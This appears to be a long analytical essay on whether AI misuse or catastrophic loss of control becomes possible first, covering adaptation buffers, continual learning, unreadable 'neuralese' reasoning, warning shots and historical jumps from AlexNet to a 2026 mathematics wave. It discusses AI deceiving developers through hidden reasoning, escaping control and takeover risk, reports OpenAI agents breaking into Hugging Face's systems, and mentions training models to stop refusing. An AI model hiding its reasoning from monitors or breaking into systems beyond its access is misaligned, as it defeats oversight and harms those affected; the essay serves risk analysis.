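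The balance between the two effects depends partly on whether performance reaches a ceiling and whether the breakthrough stays secret. If models approach a point beyond which better performance is of little practical use, the leaders stop pulling away and everyone else catches up, which mostly helps attackers. Secrecy favours the leader, because a company that keeps a new method to itself benefits from the performance effect while nobody else gains access. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI published details of the design, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. A secret breakthrough could thus bring one company closer to the control threshold without helping would-be attackers, unless somebody stole the model or the company released its weights.

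Some dangerous tools may never need as much computation as frontier models. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as much computation to train as GPT-3, and Pilz and colleagues think similar tools could help people develop bioweapons. A breakthrough that reduced the computation needed to train narrow biological models would bring misuse nearer but hardly affect loss of control. But if Byrnes is right that a brain-like system could learn on a single gaming graphics card, a small group could reach the loss-of-control threshold almost as easily as a large company.

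### How long a dangerous capability stays in few hands

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the delay before attackers catch up the "adaptation buffer", meaning the time between a capability's appearance in frontier models and its wide availability. During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare by helping power companies improve their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA, or stockpiling protective equipment. These defences raise the misuse threshold, because an attack that would once have succeeded then requires a more capable AI.

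Toner prefers this to trying to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands forever, which she compares to controlling nuclear weapons if the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling until the traces in anybody's garden were enough. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) likewise argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks useful applications along with harmful ones. Toner still supports modest delays, such as keeping the newest models private for months or years, because they lengthen the buffer. Better forecasting also lengthens it, by letting preparation begin earlier.

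Recent measurements suggest that the buffer is short. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's broad index of capabilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag for cyber capabilities at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with private questions, which suggests that public tests understate the gap. According to Epoch AI, models that can run on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 match the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier, although small models are more likely to be tuned to the tests.

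Fast progress shortens the buffer. So does slow detection, because a developer may not discover everything a model can do before releasing it. Toner also worries that someone could find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. That would leave no buffer, because nobody could recall the models. Even defensive work can help attackers. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the model GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to set up, far longer than any of these lags.

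Toner says her argument does not cover AI takeover. A dangerous model has to reach an attacker before misuse can happen, but loss of control could start inside the company that trained it, on the day training finished. This could reverse the order more simply than the route through knowledge and autonomy. In the worked example, suppose attackers get each level of capability six months after the leading company. With steady progress of 2 points a year, the delay shortens the warning interval from three years to two and a half. With the 8-point jump, the company crosses the control threshold immediately, while attackers wait six months for a model good enough to misuse. A longer adaptation buffer is good protection against misuse, but after a large enough jump it also means loss of control becomes possible first.

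### Continual learning

Today's models stop learning when their training ends. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that developers freeze a model's weights before releasing it, and that a chatbot's apparent memory is a store of notes the system looks up. Training a finished model on something new tends to overwrite what it already knew, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Google has tried adding a small memory module that updates its own weights when something surprising happens, while the main model stays frozen. Its experimental HOPE model forgets less than standard designs, but it is tiny, and Google did not test whether it could learn new skills in real settings.

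In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argued that solving the problem of learning on the job would bring "a huge discontinuity in the value of the models". He thinks people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, learn from their failures and make small improvements with practice. Teaching a language model, he wrote, is like teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next one written notes. If an AI could learn on the job, its copies could also pool what they learned in different jobs, so that one system would in effect be learning every job in the economy. Patel thought such a system might quickly become a superintelligence for practical purposes, without any further progress in algorithms.

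The jump Patel described was in the usefulness of deployed systems. Because companies rush to release whatever they have, he expected a broken early version first and "lots of heads up". His later *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* suggested an even more gradual arrival. He compared continual learning to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. GPT-3 showed in 2020 that in-context learning could be powerful, and companies have been improving it since. Patel guessed that human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years after the first product called continual learning, and that competitors would soon copy whichever company got there first.

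Two replies to the June essay describe how a gradual arrival could still be fast. In one, an *AI 2027* author agreed that clumsy versions would come first, with companies retraining a model on new experience every week and later every day, but thought AI-assisted research could compress years of improvement into months. In the other, Greenblatt reasoned that if an AI matched people at learning from few examples while using about as much computation as a brain, developers could train something vastly superhuman almost at once. Training runs at the time were approaching 10²⁷ operations, more than 3,000 times what a human brain performs in a lifetime. But, as in his dispute with Byrnes, he expected the first efficient learners to need far more computation than a brain.

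Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, doubts that continual learning is a separate breakthrough. In a 2026 interview that The Transcript Desk published as *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, he agreed that continual learning was the goal but was puzzled by new companies that treated it as a neglected problem. He thought models like GPT-3 had always been exciting because they could learn from material in their prompts, and that reinforcement learning makes them better at this. He thought existing methods had produced most of the progress so far, but he acknowledged that more ideas would be needed.

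Patel had already noticed that models improve within a session, but he complained that the improvement vanishes when the session ends. If longer sessions and better notes can make it last, Pachocki is right, and continual learning will look like a continuation of the present trend. But if lasting skill requires a model to change its own weights safely, researchers still need a new method. Pachocki knows far more than Patel about what works inside a leading company, but he was also defending that company's research plan.

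Continual learning would probably bring both thresholds nearer, but loss of control more so. By practicing in the real world, an AI might acquire the skills it most lacks for acting alone, such as recovering from obstacles and predicting how particular people will react. Employers would also want to use such systems widely, which would give the systems more opportunities to cause harm. According to Transformer, the computer scientist Yejin Choi has warned that earlier safety tests may no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning. A model could pass its tests while below the control threshold and cross it months later in ordinary use, with no new release to prompt retesting. Attackers would benefit too, since they could teach a private copy their own methods, or perhaps train it to stop refusing requests.

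### More reliable independent work

Small gains in reliability matter much more for long tasks than for short ones. If an AI succeeds at each step of a plan 99% of the time, and any uncorrected error ruins the plan, it will complete a 10-step plan about 90% of the time but a 1,000-step plan only about once in 23,000 attempts. A new method that cut the error rate from 1% to 0.1% per step would raise the chance of completing the 10-step plan to 99% and the 1,000-step plan to more than one in three.

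A human attacker who checks the AI's work every ten steps would therefore gain little from the improvement, while an AI acting alone would go from almost certain failure to a fair chance of success. So better long-range reliability favours loss of control. This calculation leaves out a capable agent's ability to notice a mistake and try something else. Pachocki thinks much of the remaining work is getting models to recognise whether they are making progress.

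Some kinds of misuse would also become possible sooner. An agent that could run a whole cyberattack on its own would let one unskilled criminal attack hundreds of targets at once. It would help less with biological attacks, because somebody would still have to do the laboratory work.

Reliability also changes how people treat AI. Redwood Research argues that companies restrict today's systems and check their output mostly because the systems aren't good enough to be used any other way, and that as they improve, companies will run them at huge scale with broad access and little supervision because doing so will be profitable. It roughly guesses that if a company took no special precautions against hidden misalignment, AI that made AI research three times faster would pose a total danger about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover. The figure rises to about 5% at ten times faster and about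 25% at full automation of the research. Redwood Research calls these numbers very uncertain, but by its estimates an unexpected jump from three times faster to ten would multiply the risk by twenty.

Pachocki expected this kind of autonomy to grow gradually. In early 2026 he thought models able to work alone for a couple of days were not far off, and that users would slowly give them vaguer instructions and less supervision.

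### Reasoning that humans cannot read

Reasoning models write out their steps in ordinary language, so overseers can check those steps for signs of trouble. Pachocki says OpenAI deliberately rewards only the final answer, so that training does not push the model to hide anything in its reasoning. OpenAI also keeps the full reasoning from users, because a company that showed it to customers would eventually have to make it polite. As models think for longer, overseers have more to inspect. Pachocki calls this monitoring one of several tools and far from a complete solution.

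A new design could let a model pass long strings of numbers, instead of words, from one step of its reasoning to the next. Researchers call this "neuralese", and it could be attractive because a string of numbers can carry more information than a word. Redwood Research expects models with powerful hidden reasoning to be more likely to deceive their developers and work against them without the developers detecting this behavior or training it out.

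A shift to unreadable reasoning could make loss of control more likely even if it added nothing to what AI can do. It would affect both whether a system would act against people and whether anyone would notice beforehand. The warning interval might be just as long but contain fewer warnings. The risk of misuse would hardly change, because an attacker needs readable instructions and doesn't much care how the model arrived at them. However, any general gain in ability that came with the new design would help attackers along with everyone else.

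Several of these advances could arrive together. Greenblatt thinks it is very plausible that better continual learning will build on in-context learning, perhaps through neuralese, and says this would greatly increase the risk of misalignment. Such a system would learn while in use, work for long periods and reason in a form people couldn't read.

### Is misuse first the safer order?

People who find the usual order reassuring often assume that a misuse disaster would shock governments into action while there was still time. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) reports that many researchers expect costly safety measures to become politically possible only after harmful incidents or near misses, known as "warning shots". In *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry*, the activist Holly Elmore (2025) calls this a fantasy of winning support without effort.

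Past disasters give some support to both sides. The Option Space studied several and found that the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986 led to two binding international conventions within five months. The fallout had crossed borders and its source was clear, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already had the experts and the standing to draft a treaty that both Cold War blocs would accept. The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 led to a treaty in 1987, but scientists had identified the danger in 1974, and by the time of the treaty the chemical company DuPont had profitable substitutes to sell. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 harmed no other country and led to no treaty, but it did lead the American nuclear industry to set up mutual inspections, which operators around the world copied after Chernobyl. A modest warning can therefore be useful later,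 even if governments do little at the time.

COVID-19 was far deadlier than any of these but led to a much weaker agreement. Governments took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic treaty, which has no direct means of enforcement and does not include the United States. The Option Space concludes that shocks lead to international agreements when institutions already exist, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, political interests line up and workable solutions are ready. AI meets several of these conditions poorly. Investigators might never establish whether an AI had helped to make a virus, and no international body for AI has the expertise and authority that the atomic agency had in 1986. Three years of negotiation would use up the entire warning interval in the slowest version of the worked example.

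*Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that people might learn the wrong lesson from an AI disaster. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, AI companies could say that the real danger had always been bad people, and that the world urgently needed a more powerful AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked a model into helping, they could say that a smarter model would have seen through the trick. Yudkowsky and Soares note that research on making viruses more dangerous continued largely unhindered after COVID-19, even though nobody had ruled out a laboratory leak as its cause. But they also say that politicians already worried about superintelligence might use a smaller AI disaster to stop the race to build it, much as American officials who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government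 used the attacks of 11 September 2001 to do so.

The call for stronger defensive AI could be sincere. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use their best models to find software flaws before attackers exploit them with weaker models, though they doubt that this works as well in biology, where attackers may have a lasting advantage. After a major cyberattack, building better AI for defence might be a sensible response to misuse and still bring the loss-of-control threshold closer.

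*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similarly gloomy conclusion from a mathematical model of two developers racing towards very advanced AI. A warning shot convinces both that a catastrophe would be more harmful than they had thought. But each would suffer that harm whichever of them caused it, so the harm cancels out when a developer compares leading with following. Caution alone gives neither a reason to fall behind. A developer that believes it is safer than its rival has more reason to hurry after a warning shot. Suppose it sees a 10% chance of catastrophe if it wins and a 20% chance if its rival wins. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100 units, winning reduces the expected loss by 10. If a warning shot raises the estimated loss to 300, winning reduces the expected loss by 30. In the model, a shock severe enough to make governments impose liability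 for the damage would change these incentives.

It is probably safer for disruptive misuse to become possible before catastrophic loss of control, but the advantage is smaller than it seems. This order helps most when the interval between the two is long, when the misuse disaster is small enough for governments to keep functioning, and when people have prepared a response that also addresses loss of control. A breakthrough that shortened the interval would leave less time to prepare that response. People would learn more about loss of control from an AI's failed attempt to escape it than from any terrorist attack, but this would require an AI with goals that led it to try and without the ability to succeed.

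The American response to one such scare has so far followed both patterns. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That month, members of both parties proposed a law that would make leading companies build a shutdown switch, as Stan (2026) reported in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) described further demands for information in September. Senators also disagreed at a hearing that month about whether slowing AI down would give China the lead, as Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*.

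## Past shifts in machine learning and how sudden they were

Only a sudden breakthrough could skip much of the warning interval, and the history of technology gives some idea of how often they happen. The fullest count is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The group added cases until 2020 and found ten events that each clearly brought more than a century of progress at once. It also examined two trends in AI, chess and image recognition, and found no jump of even ten years in either. The evidence from shifts in Go, language, reasoning and mathematics is more mixed.

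### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts started from developments that people suspected of being sudden, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin. For each one it looked for something measurable, such as the weight of cotton one person could clean in a day, and estimated how fast that number had been rising. It then worked out how many years early each new record came. Suppose the previous record was *y*₀ in year *t*₀, progress had been running at *r* a year, and somebody set a new record of *y*₁ in year *t*₁. The size of the jump in years is

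(*y*₁ − *y*₀) / *r* − (*t*₁ − *t*₀)

AI Impacts recorded a discontinuity when a new record was more than ten years ahead of the earlier rate of progress, and called it large if it was more than a hundred years ahead. In its example, progress has run at 2 units a year and the old record, set five years ago, is 600 units. A new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress in 5 years, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts called a discontinuity "robust" if it judged the earlier trend clear enough for the jump to stand out.

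AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found 88 discontinuities, 14 of which were both large and robust. Those 14 came from ten events and affected 12 of the trends (32%). *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the events, which include the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first nuclear weapons. Before nuclear weapons, explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half to twice the power of TNT by weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

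The 32% figure is too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts looked specifically for jumps. In a note on its methods, AI Impacts (2019) says that it followed no formal procedure for choosing cases and that they are probably "heavily skewed" towards large discontinuities. In *A prior for technological discontinuities* (2020), Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. He read up on each and judged that 12 (24%) had gone through a big discontinuity. He guessed that about a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would lower the share to 8%. His sample is fairer, but his judgements are much rougher, because he relied mostly on encyclopaedia entries and measured nothing.

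The measured size of a jump also depends on the trend people expected beforehand. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes were growing exponentially. If they were growing faster than that, as warships had been, it was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

AI Impacts separated trends in a single product feature, such as a ship's size, from trends in how well a product does its job overall. It found 32 large discontinuities in the 16 feature trends and none in the six trends in overall performance. Nuclear weapons, for example, brought about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate in energy per unit of weight, but AI Impacts could not establish that they were any cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same effect. Six trends are very few, but the result suggests that a jump in one AI ability is much more likely than a jump in all of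 them at once.

Steady progress can also produce a jump when it crosses a threshold. Ships held the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, although aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903. No aeroplane could take the record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping, and by then aeroplanes were around four times as fast as the best liners. A similar jump came in 1957, when the first intercontinental missile flew, and Grace points out that anyone who had followed the range and speed of long-distance rockets could have predicted it. She also noticed that a jump often starts a period of faster progress. Fifteen of the trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of growth, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump.

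Measuring jumps in years of progress at the previous rate can make a large jump look small when a field is already moving fast. A commenter on Sempere's essay imagined a secret project that spent $1 trillion when the largest AI projects cost about $100 million. Because the computation used in the largest training runs had been growing about tenfold a year, this would have counted as a jump of slightly under four years, too small for AI Impacts to record as a discontinuity. Yet if AI would normally take three years to get from the misuse threshold to the control threshold, a jump of that size would skip the whole interval. The absence of ten-year jumps in AI is therefore only slightly reassuring.

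Another commenter objected that almost any development looks continuous if you find the right graph afterwards, and asked how continuous progress in large ships had seemed to Tokugawa Japan or the Aztecs. Sempere replied, correctly, that he had not looked for smooth graphs. But a trend that only specialists follow may not warn the other people who need to respond.

### AlexNet

In 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto entered a neural network called AlexNet in a contest to label photographs. Most rival programs looked for visual features that people had designed by hand, such as particular patterns of edges. AlexNet learned its own features from 1.2 million labelled photographs. Training took five to six days on two gaming graphics cards.

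The ImageNet contest counted an answer as wrong if the correct label was not among a program's five guesses. The best entry had an error rate of 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012, AlexNet got 16.4%, or 15.3% in a version trained partly on extra pictures. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* compares the 16.4% result with the earlier rate of progress. The error rate had been falling by 2.4 percentage points a year, and AlexNet cut it by 9.4, which is almost four years of progress in one. That put AlexNet about three years ahead of the earlier trend. The lead is four years if progress is measured on a logarithmic scale, and six if it is measured by the reciprocal of the error rate.

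These figures come from a trend based on only two contests, so they could easily be wrong by several years in either direction. The later contests are more informative. The best error rate fell to 11.7% in 2013, 6.7% in 2014 and 3.6% in 2015. At the rate of 2010 to 2011, halving the error would have taken nearly eight years, but after AlexNet it took less than a year and a half. This fits Grace's observation that a jump often starts a faster rate of growth. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* reports an error rate of 5.1% for the better of two human testers, so programs went from about three times that person's error rate to below it in three years.

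Little about AlexNet's basic design was new. The best-known version of LeNet, a network of the same general type, dates from 1998, and researchers had published the usual way of training such networks in the 1980s. They had lacked fast enough chips and a large enough collection of pictures. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, the ImageNet collection attracted little attention between its release in 2009 and AlexNet's success. Researchers changed direction very quickly after seeing AlexNet's result, and by 2014 almost every entrant in the ImageNet competition used a network of this kind.

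AlexNet is the best historical support for Byrnes's forecast, in which a small team suddenly makes an unfashionable method work on cheap hardware. But it differs from that forecast in two ways. Weaker versions of the method had been useful for years, with banks using networks like LeNet to read cheques in the 1990s. And AlexNet could only label images, so other researchers had to adapt the method to speech, translation and games one at a time.

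### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

Before 2015, the best Go programs chose their moves by playing out thousands of semi-random games from each position. DeepMind's AlphaGo added two neural networks, one to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning. The networks learned first from human games and then from games AlphaGo played against itself. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one.

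Go players measure strength in Elo points, on a scale where a 400-point lead means winning about ten games for every one lost. In DeepMind's tests, the strongest commercial program, Crazy Stone, was rated about 1,930. AlphaGo reached about 2,890 on a single machine and 3,140 on many machines. The version that beat Lee Sedol reached about 3,740. In October 2017 DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games and reached about 5,185. The best rating had risen by more than 3,200 points in roughly two years.

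AlphaGo's jump in strength was probably due in large part to spending on training, but better methods clearly mattered too. A commenter on Sempere's essay attributed the jump to spending, since no one had ever put comparable resources into a Go program. Extra hardware during play, however, accounted for little of it. DeepMind's figures put AlphaGo about 960 rating points ahead of Crazy Stone on one machine, and using many machines added only 250. AlphaGo Zero is even harder to explain by hardware. It played on one machine with four of Google's specialised chips, while the version that beat Lee Sedol used 48, and it beat that version in all 100 games they played.

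The separate ideas behind AlphaGo were old. A backgammon program had learned from games against itself in the early 1990s, and Go programs had used random playouts since 2006. DeepMind was the first to combine these ideas with large neural networks at full scale. Others caught up within about two years. A program from the Chinese company Tencent won a major computer Go tournament in March 2017. In May 2018 Facebook released ELF OpenGo, a copy of DeepMind's approach that anyone could download, which won all 20 of its games against top professionals. ELF OpenGo came out 28 months after DeepMind's first AlphaGo paper but only seven months after the AlphaGo Zero paper.

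This skill was confined to Go. AlphaZero, the successor that Byrnes and Greenblatt both draw on, could also learn chess and shogi, but DeepMind had to train a separate network for each game. AI Impacts' study found a smooth trend in chess, and its most noticeable feature was a point in 2008 that was four years ahead of the trend. The study's chess ratings come from a Swedish association and don't include AlphaZero, so they cannot show how far ahead of other chess programs it was.

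### The transformer

Eight Google researchers introduced the transformer in June 2017. It has had by far the greatest consequences of these methods, but at first it caused the smallest jump. Earlier translation networks mostly read a sentence one word at a time and kept a running summary. A transformer uses a technique called attention to relate every word directly to every other word. It can process all the words of a training sentence at once, so it makes much better use of chips that do many calculations in parallel.

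On a standard test of English-to-German translation, the transformer scored 28.4 on a scale that measures overlap with human translations. The best earlier system, a combination of several networks that took more computation to train, scored about 26.4. Specialists found the improvement impressive, but an ordinary user might not have noticed it. Translation systems had used attention since 2014, and the Google team showed that a network could do without the machinery for processing text word by word.

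Researchers took up the design within about a year. OpenAI built its first GPT model on it in June 2018, and Google followed with BERT, a model for analysing text, that October. Much of the later progress came from making models larger. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion adjustable weights in 2019, a Microsoft model had 17 billion in February 2020, and GPT-3 had 175 billion a few months later. Sempere suggested that GPT-3 might have been a discontinuity for language models. Commenters replied that OpenAI had worked out how performance improved with size, spent more money and got roughly the improvement it predicted.

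ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, more than five years after the transformer was introduced, and had an estimated 100 million users within about two months. Its arrival seemed sudden to most people, but progress had been gradual for researchers, who had been using similar models for two years. The main additions were training to follow instructions and hold a conversation, and a free website.

*New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that the next paradigm might not take so long, because most of the five years went into building up to larger training runs, and companies now own the chips. They could quickly give a promising new method enough computation to train a model the size of a human brain. This argument is persuasive about hardware, but developers also had to discover that larger models were worth the money and learn how to make them follow instructions. A very different method might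 require its own lessons. The transformer shows that a general method can spread slowly, though this was partly because companies had so little computing power in 2017.

### Reasoning models

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train its first reasoning model, o1, which it announced on 12 September 2024. GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released four months earlier, solved an average of 12% of the problems on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a 15-question contest for strong high-school students. The new model solved 74% with one attempt at each problem, and 83% when it made 64 attempts and gave the most common answer.

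An experiment by the Chinese company DeepSeek shows more clearly how much of such a gain comes from the training method. DeepSeek took a single pretrained model and applied only reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers that a program could check. The model's score on the same examination rose from 15.6% to 71%. DeepSeek later said the extra training behind its reasoning models cost $294,000, about a twentieth of the $5.6 million it had reported for training the underlying model. The same procedure might have achieved little with a much weaker model.

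The ideas were again a few years old. In 2021 and early 2022, researchers had found that language models did better at arithmetic and word problems if they wrote out intermediate steps, and others soon began training models on the written solutions that led to correct answers. Reinforcement learning is decades old. OpenAI did not explain in detail how it had combined these ideas, but secrecy gave it only a brief lead. DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model, on 20 January 2025, four months after OpenAI announced o1 and less than seven weeks after o1's full release. R1 scored 79.8% on the examination, against 79.2% for the full version of o1.

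DeepSeek also used R1's output to train six smaller models. One with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% and can run in compressed form on a good gaming graphics card. The smallest, with 1.5 billion, scored 28.9%, still well above GPT-4o. An attacker who wanted this particular ability would not have had to wait long or spend much.

Reasoning models moved part of the cost of good performance from training to use. Suppose a company spends $100 million training a model that then gives a billion answers of 500 tokens each (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). At $10 per million tokens, the answers cost $5 million. If the model instead writes 10,000 tokens to reach each answer, the answers cost $100 million, as much as the training. In return, the company can get better results on hard questions without training a bigger model.

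A model can now do more when somebody pays for more thinking, which affects the risks of both misuse and loss of control. A safety test with a small budget may miss what a richer user could get out of the model. Running costs may also hold back an AI that has escaped its developer, since every copy would need a lot of computing power to perform at its best, but an attacker who needs only a few good answers would pay much less.

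o1's gains covered more kinds of task than AlexNet's or AlphaGo's, but not all. OpenAI reported large gains in mathematics, competitive programming and graduate-level science questions, but human raters did not prefer the preview version of o1 to GPT-4o on some ordinary writing tasks. The gains were largest on tasks where a program can check the answer, which is also where this kind of training is easiest.

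### The 2026 wave in mathematics

Leading models still struggled with arithmetic in 2023, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. In July 2025, several leading models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) calls this the tipping point, although Olympiad problems have known answers and research problems do not. Some time later, in Epoch AI's *Daniel Litt AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt still used the Olympiad result as a baseline for the hardest problems AI could solve.

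AI then began to solve research problems in quick succession. The unit distance conjecture was resolved in May 2026, and a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra, followed in July. That summer an internal version of OpenAI's model Astra solved ten open problems, using tokens that OpenAI said would have cost customers roughly $2,000 in total (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 more problems, out of about 4,000 it had tried, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. One paper proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which the mathematician Tim Santens had thought "complete science fiction" (Proofs and Prompts, *100+ reactions to 100+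 solutions*, 2026). Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, settled the Riemann hypothesis itself on 20 November.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) provides the best measure of the change. It ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in six months. The previous record for a whole year was four, and the total for 1992 to 2025 was below 32. That total works out to at most about 0.9 problems a year, so the six months brought at least 35 years of progress at the earlier rate. By AI Impacts' formula, this is a jump of more than 34 years, several times larger than AlexNet's and well past AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. The comparison has the same selection bias as AI Impacts' own cases, because nobody would have made this count if mathematics had not just changed so much.

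AI could have made a jump like this without any new method, by passing a threshold of ability. Open problems are the ones that mathematicians have not solved, so an AI slightly weaker than the best mathematicians would solve hardly any of them, however fast it was improving. Once it became slightly stronger in the right respects, it would solve many within months. The speed record for crossing the Atlantic jumped in a similar way when aeroplanes gained enough range to make the trip.

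Several facts support this explanation. A publicly available model, GPT-5.4 Pro, had already helped to settle a problem on a well-known list earlier in the year, so the wave did not start with one secret system. Two competing companies then produced major results within a few months of each other, which would be quite a coincidence if each had needed a separate breakthrough. The companies also did not simply spend vastly more on every problem. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, almost all of its 372 results came from a single agent and a single prompt. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary computation, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000.

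The results themselves also suggest wider and better use of known techniques. The mathematician Roman Sauer found that two of OpenAI's solutions, to problems he thought could hardly be further apart, both relied on a construction from his own papers. Leech and colleagues note that the paper on the weaker Riemann hypothesis describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Only 21% of the 372 results were counterexamples, so the models did more than search for isolated exceptions to a rule.

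Much of the improvement probably came from a known method. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) suggests that the change may come from training models on results that can be checked, as well as on text written by people. o1 and R1 were trained in essentially this way, and the method suits mathematics well because a computer can check a formal proof. But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of its October results, with short summaries of the model's attempts. Outsiders do not know how it trained the model, so a further change in method may have contributed. The models' log-perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict unseen text, offers a separate check. On present evidence, continued improvement that crossed a threshold is the better explanation, but it is not certain.

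Other fields did not all change at the same time. *How much has discovery accelerated?* compared public records up to August 2026 and found a sharp rise in the discovery of software flaws. The developers of OpenSSL, a widely used security program, disclosed 6 flaws in all of 2025 and 39 in about the first seven months of 2026. But seven measures of better algorithms, including the speed of training small neural networks and the strength of the chess program Stockfish, showed no clear acceleration. Companies may keep their own improvements in algorithms secret, so this is only weak evidence that progress there has not accelerated. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, although he expects that people who understood the ideas would eventually find some.

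### Comparing the shifts

| Shift | Before and after | Age of the main ideas | How fast it spread | How broad it was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | Labelling error from 25.8% to 16.4% in a year | 14 years or more | Almost all contest entrants within 2 years | Images at first |
| AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero, 2015–17 | About 1,930 to 5,185 Elo points in 2 years | About 10 to 25 years | Downloadable equivalent after 28 months | One game per trained network |
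| Transformer, 2017 | Translation score from 26.4 to 28.4 | 3 years | Researchers within about a year, the public after 5 | Eventually almost everything |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | Mathematics contest score from 12% to 74% in 4 months | About 3 years | Open-weight equivalent after 4 months | Mathematics, programming and science |
| Mathematics, 2026 | From at most 4 leading problems a year to 32 in 6 months | About 2 years, if it continues the reasoning method | At least two companies within the same 6 months | Most areas of mathematics |

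Jumps within one field are common. Four of the five cases include progress that would have taken years at the earlier rate, and in Go and mathematics the best systems went from below the top humans to well above them, at least in some respects, in about two years. Cyberattack skills could plausibly jump similarly, because a program can often check whether an attack on software has worked. Laboratory biology gives slower and less reliable feedback, so training that relies on such feedback should help less there. Either danger could suddenly come closer if it depended mostly on skills that a computer can check.

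None of the five cases was a sudden jump across all abilities. The transformer came closest to being general, but its value took years to become clear. Reasoning models arrived quickly, but they improved some skills far more than others. Catastrophic loss of control requires several skills, so a jump in just one would leave the rest as obstacles. The lack of past examples is limited evidence against a sudden general jump in the future, because until recently no single system had enough different abilities for anyone to observe one, and the two most recent shifts were both broader and faster than AlexNet.

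The time others take to catch up has shrunk more clearly. People waited more than two years for a downloadable Go program as good as a professional, but only four months for an equivalent of o1. The adaptation buffer Toner describes is therefore likely to be short after a similar breakthrough.

Specialists could have read about the main ideas behind each of these shifts years beforehand. This is less useful as a warning than it might seem, because the research literature is also full of old ideas that never led to anything, and very few people picked out the right ones in advance.

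These cases are also weak evidence about a method unlike any of them. They amount to fewer than five independent examples, because all five used neural networks, reasoning models grew out of transformer-based language models, and the mathematics results probably depended heavily on the training behind reasoning models. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* estimates the chance of another major change using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it is likely to continue. If nothing has replaced the transformer in *T* years, the chance of a replacement within the next *t* years is *t* / (*T* + *t*). The transformer has lasted nine years, so the rule gives a 25% chance of a replacement within three years. The essay predicts that such a change would keep progress going at about the same rate, because past paradigms took over where the previous one stopped giving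 good returns. Lindy's law gives a rough idea of when a new paradigm might arrive, but not of how large a jump it would cause.

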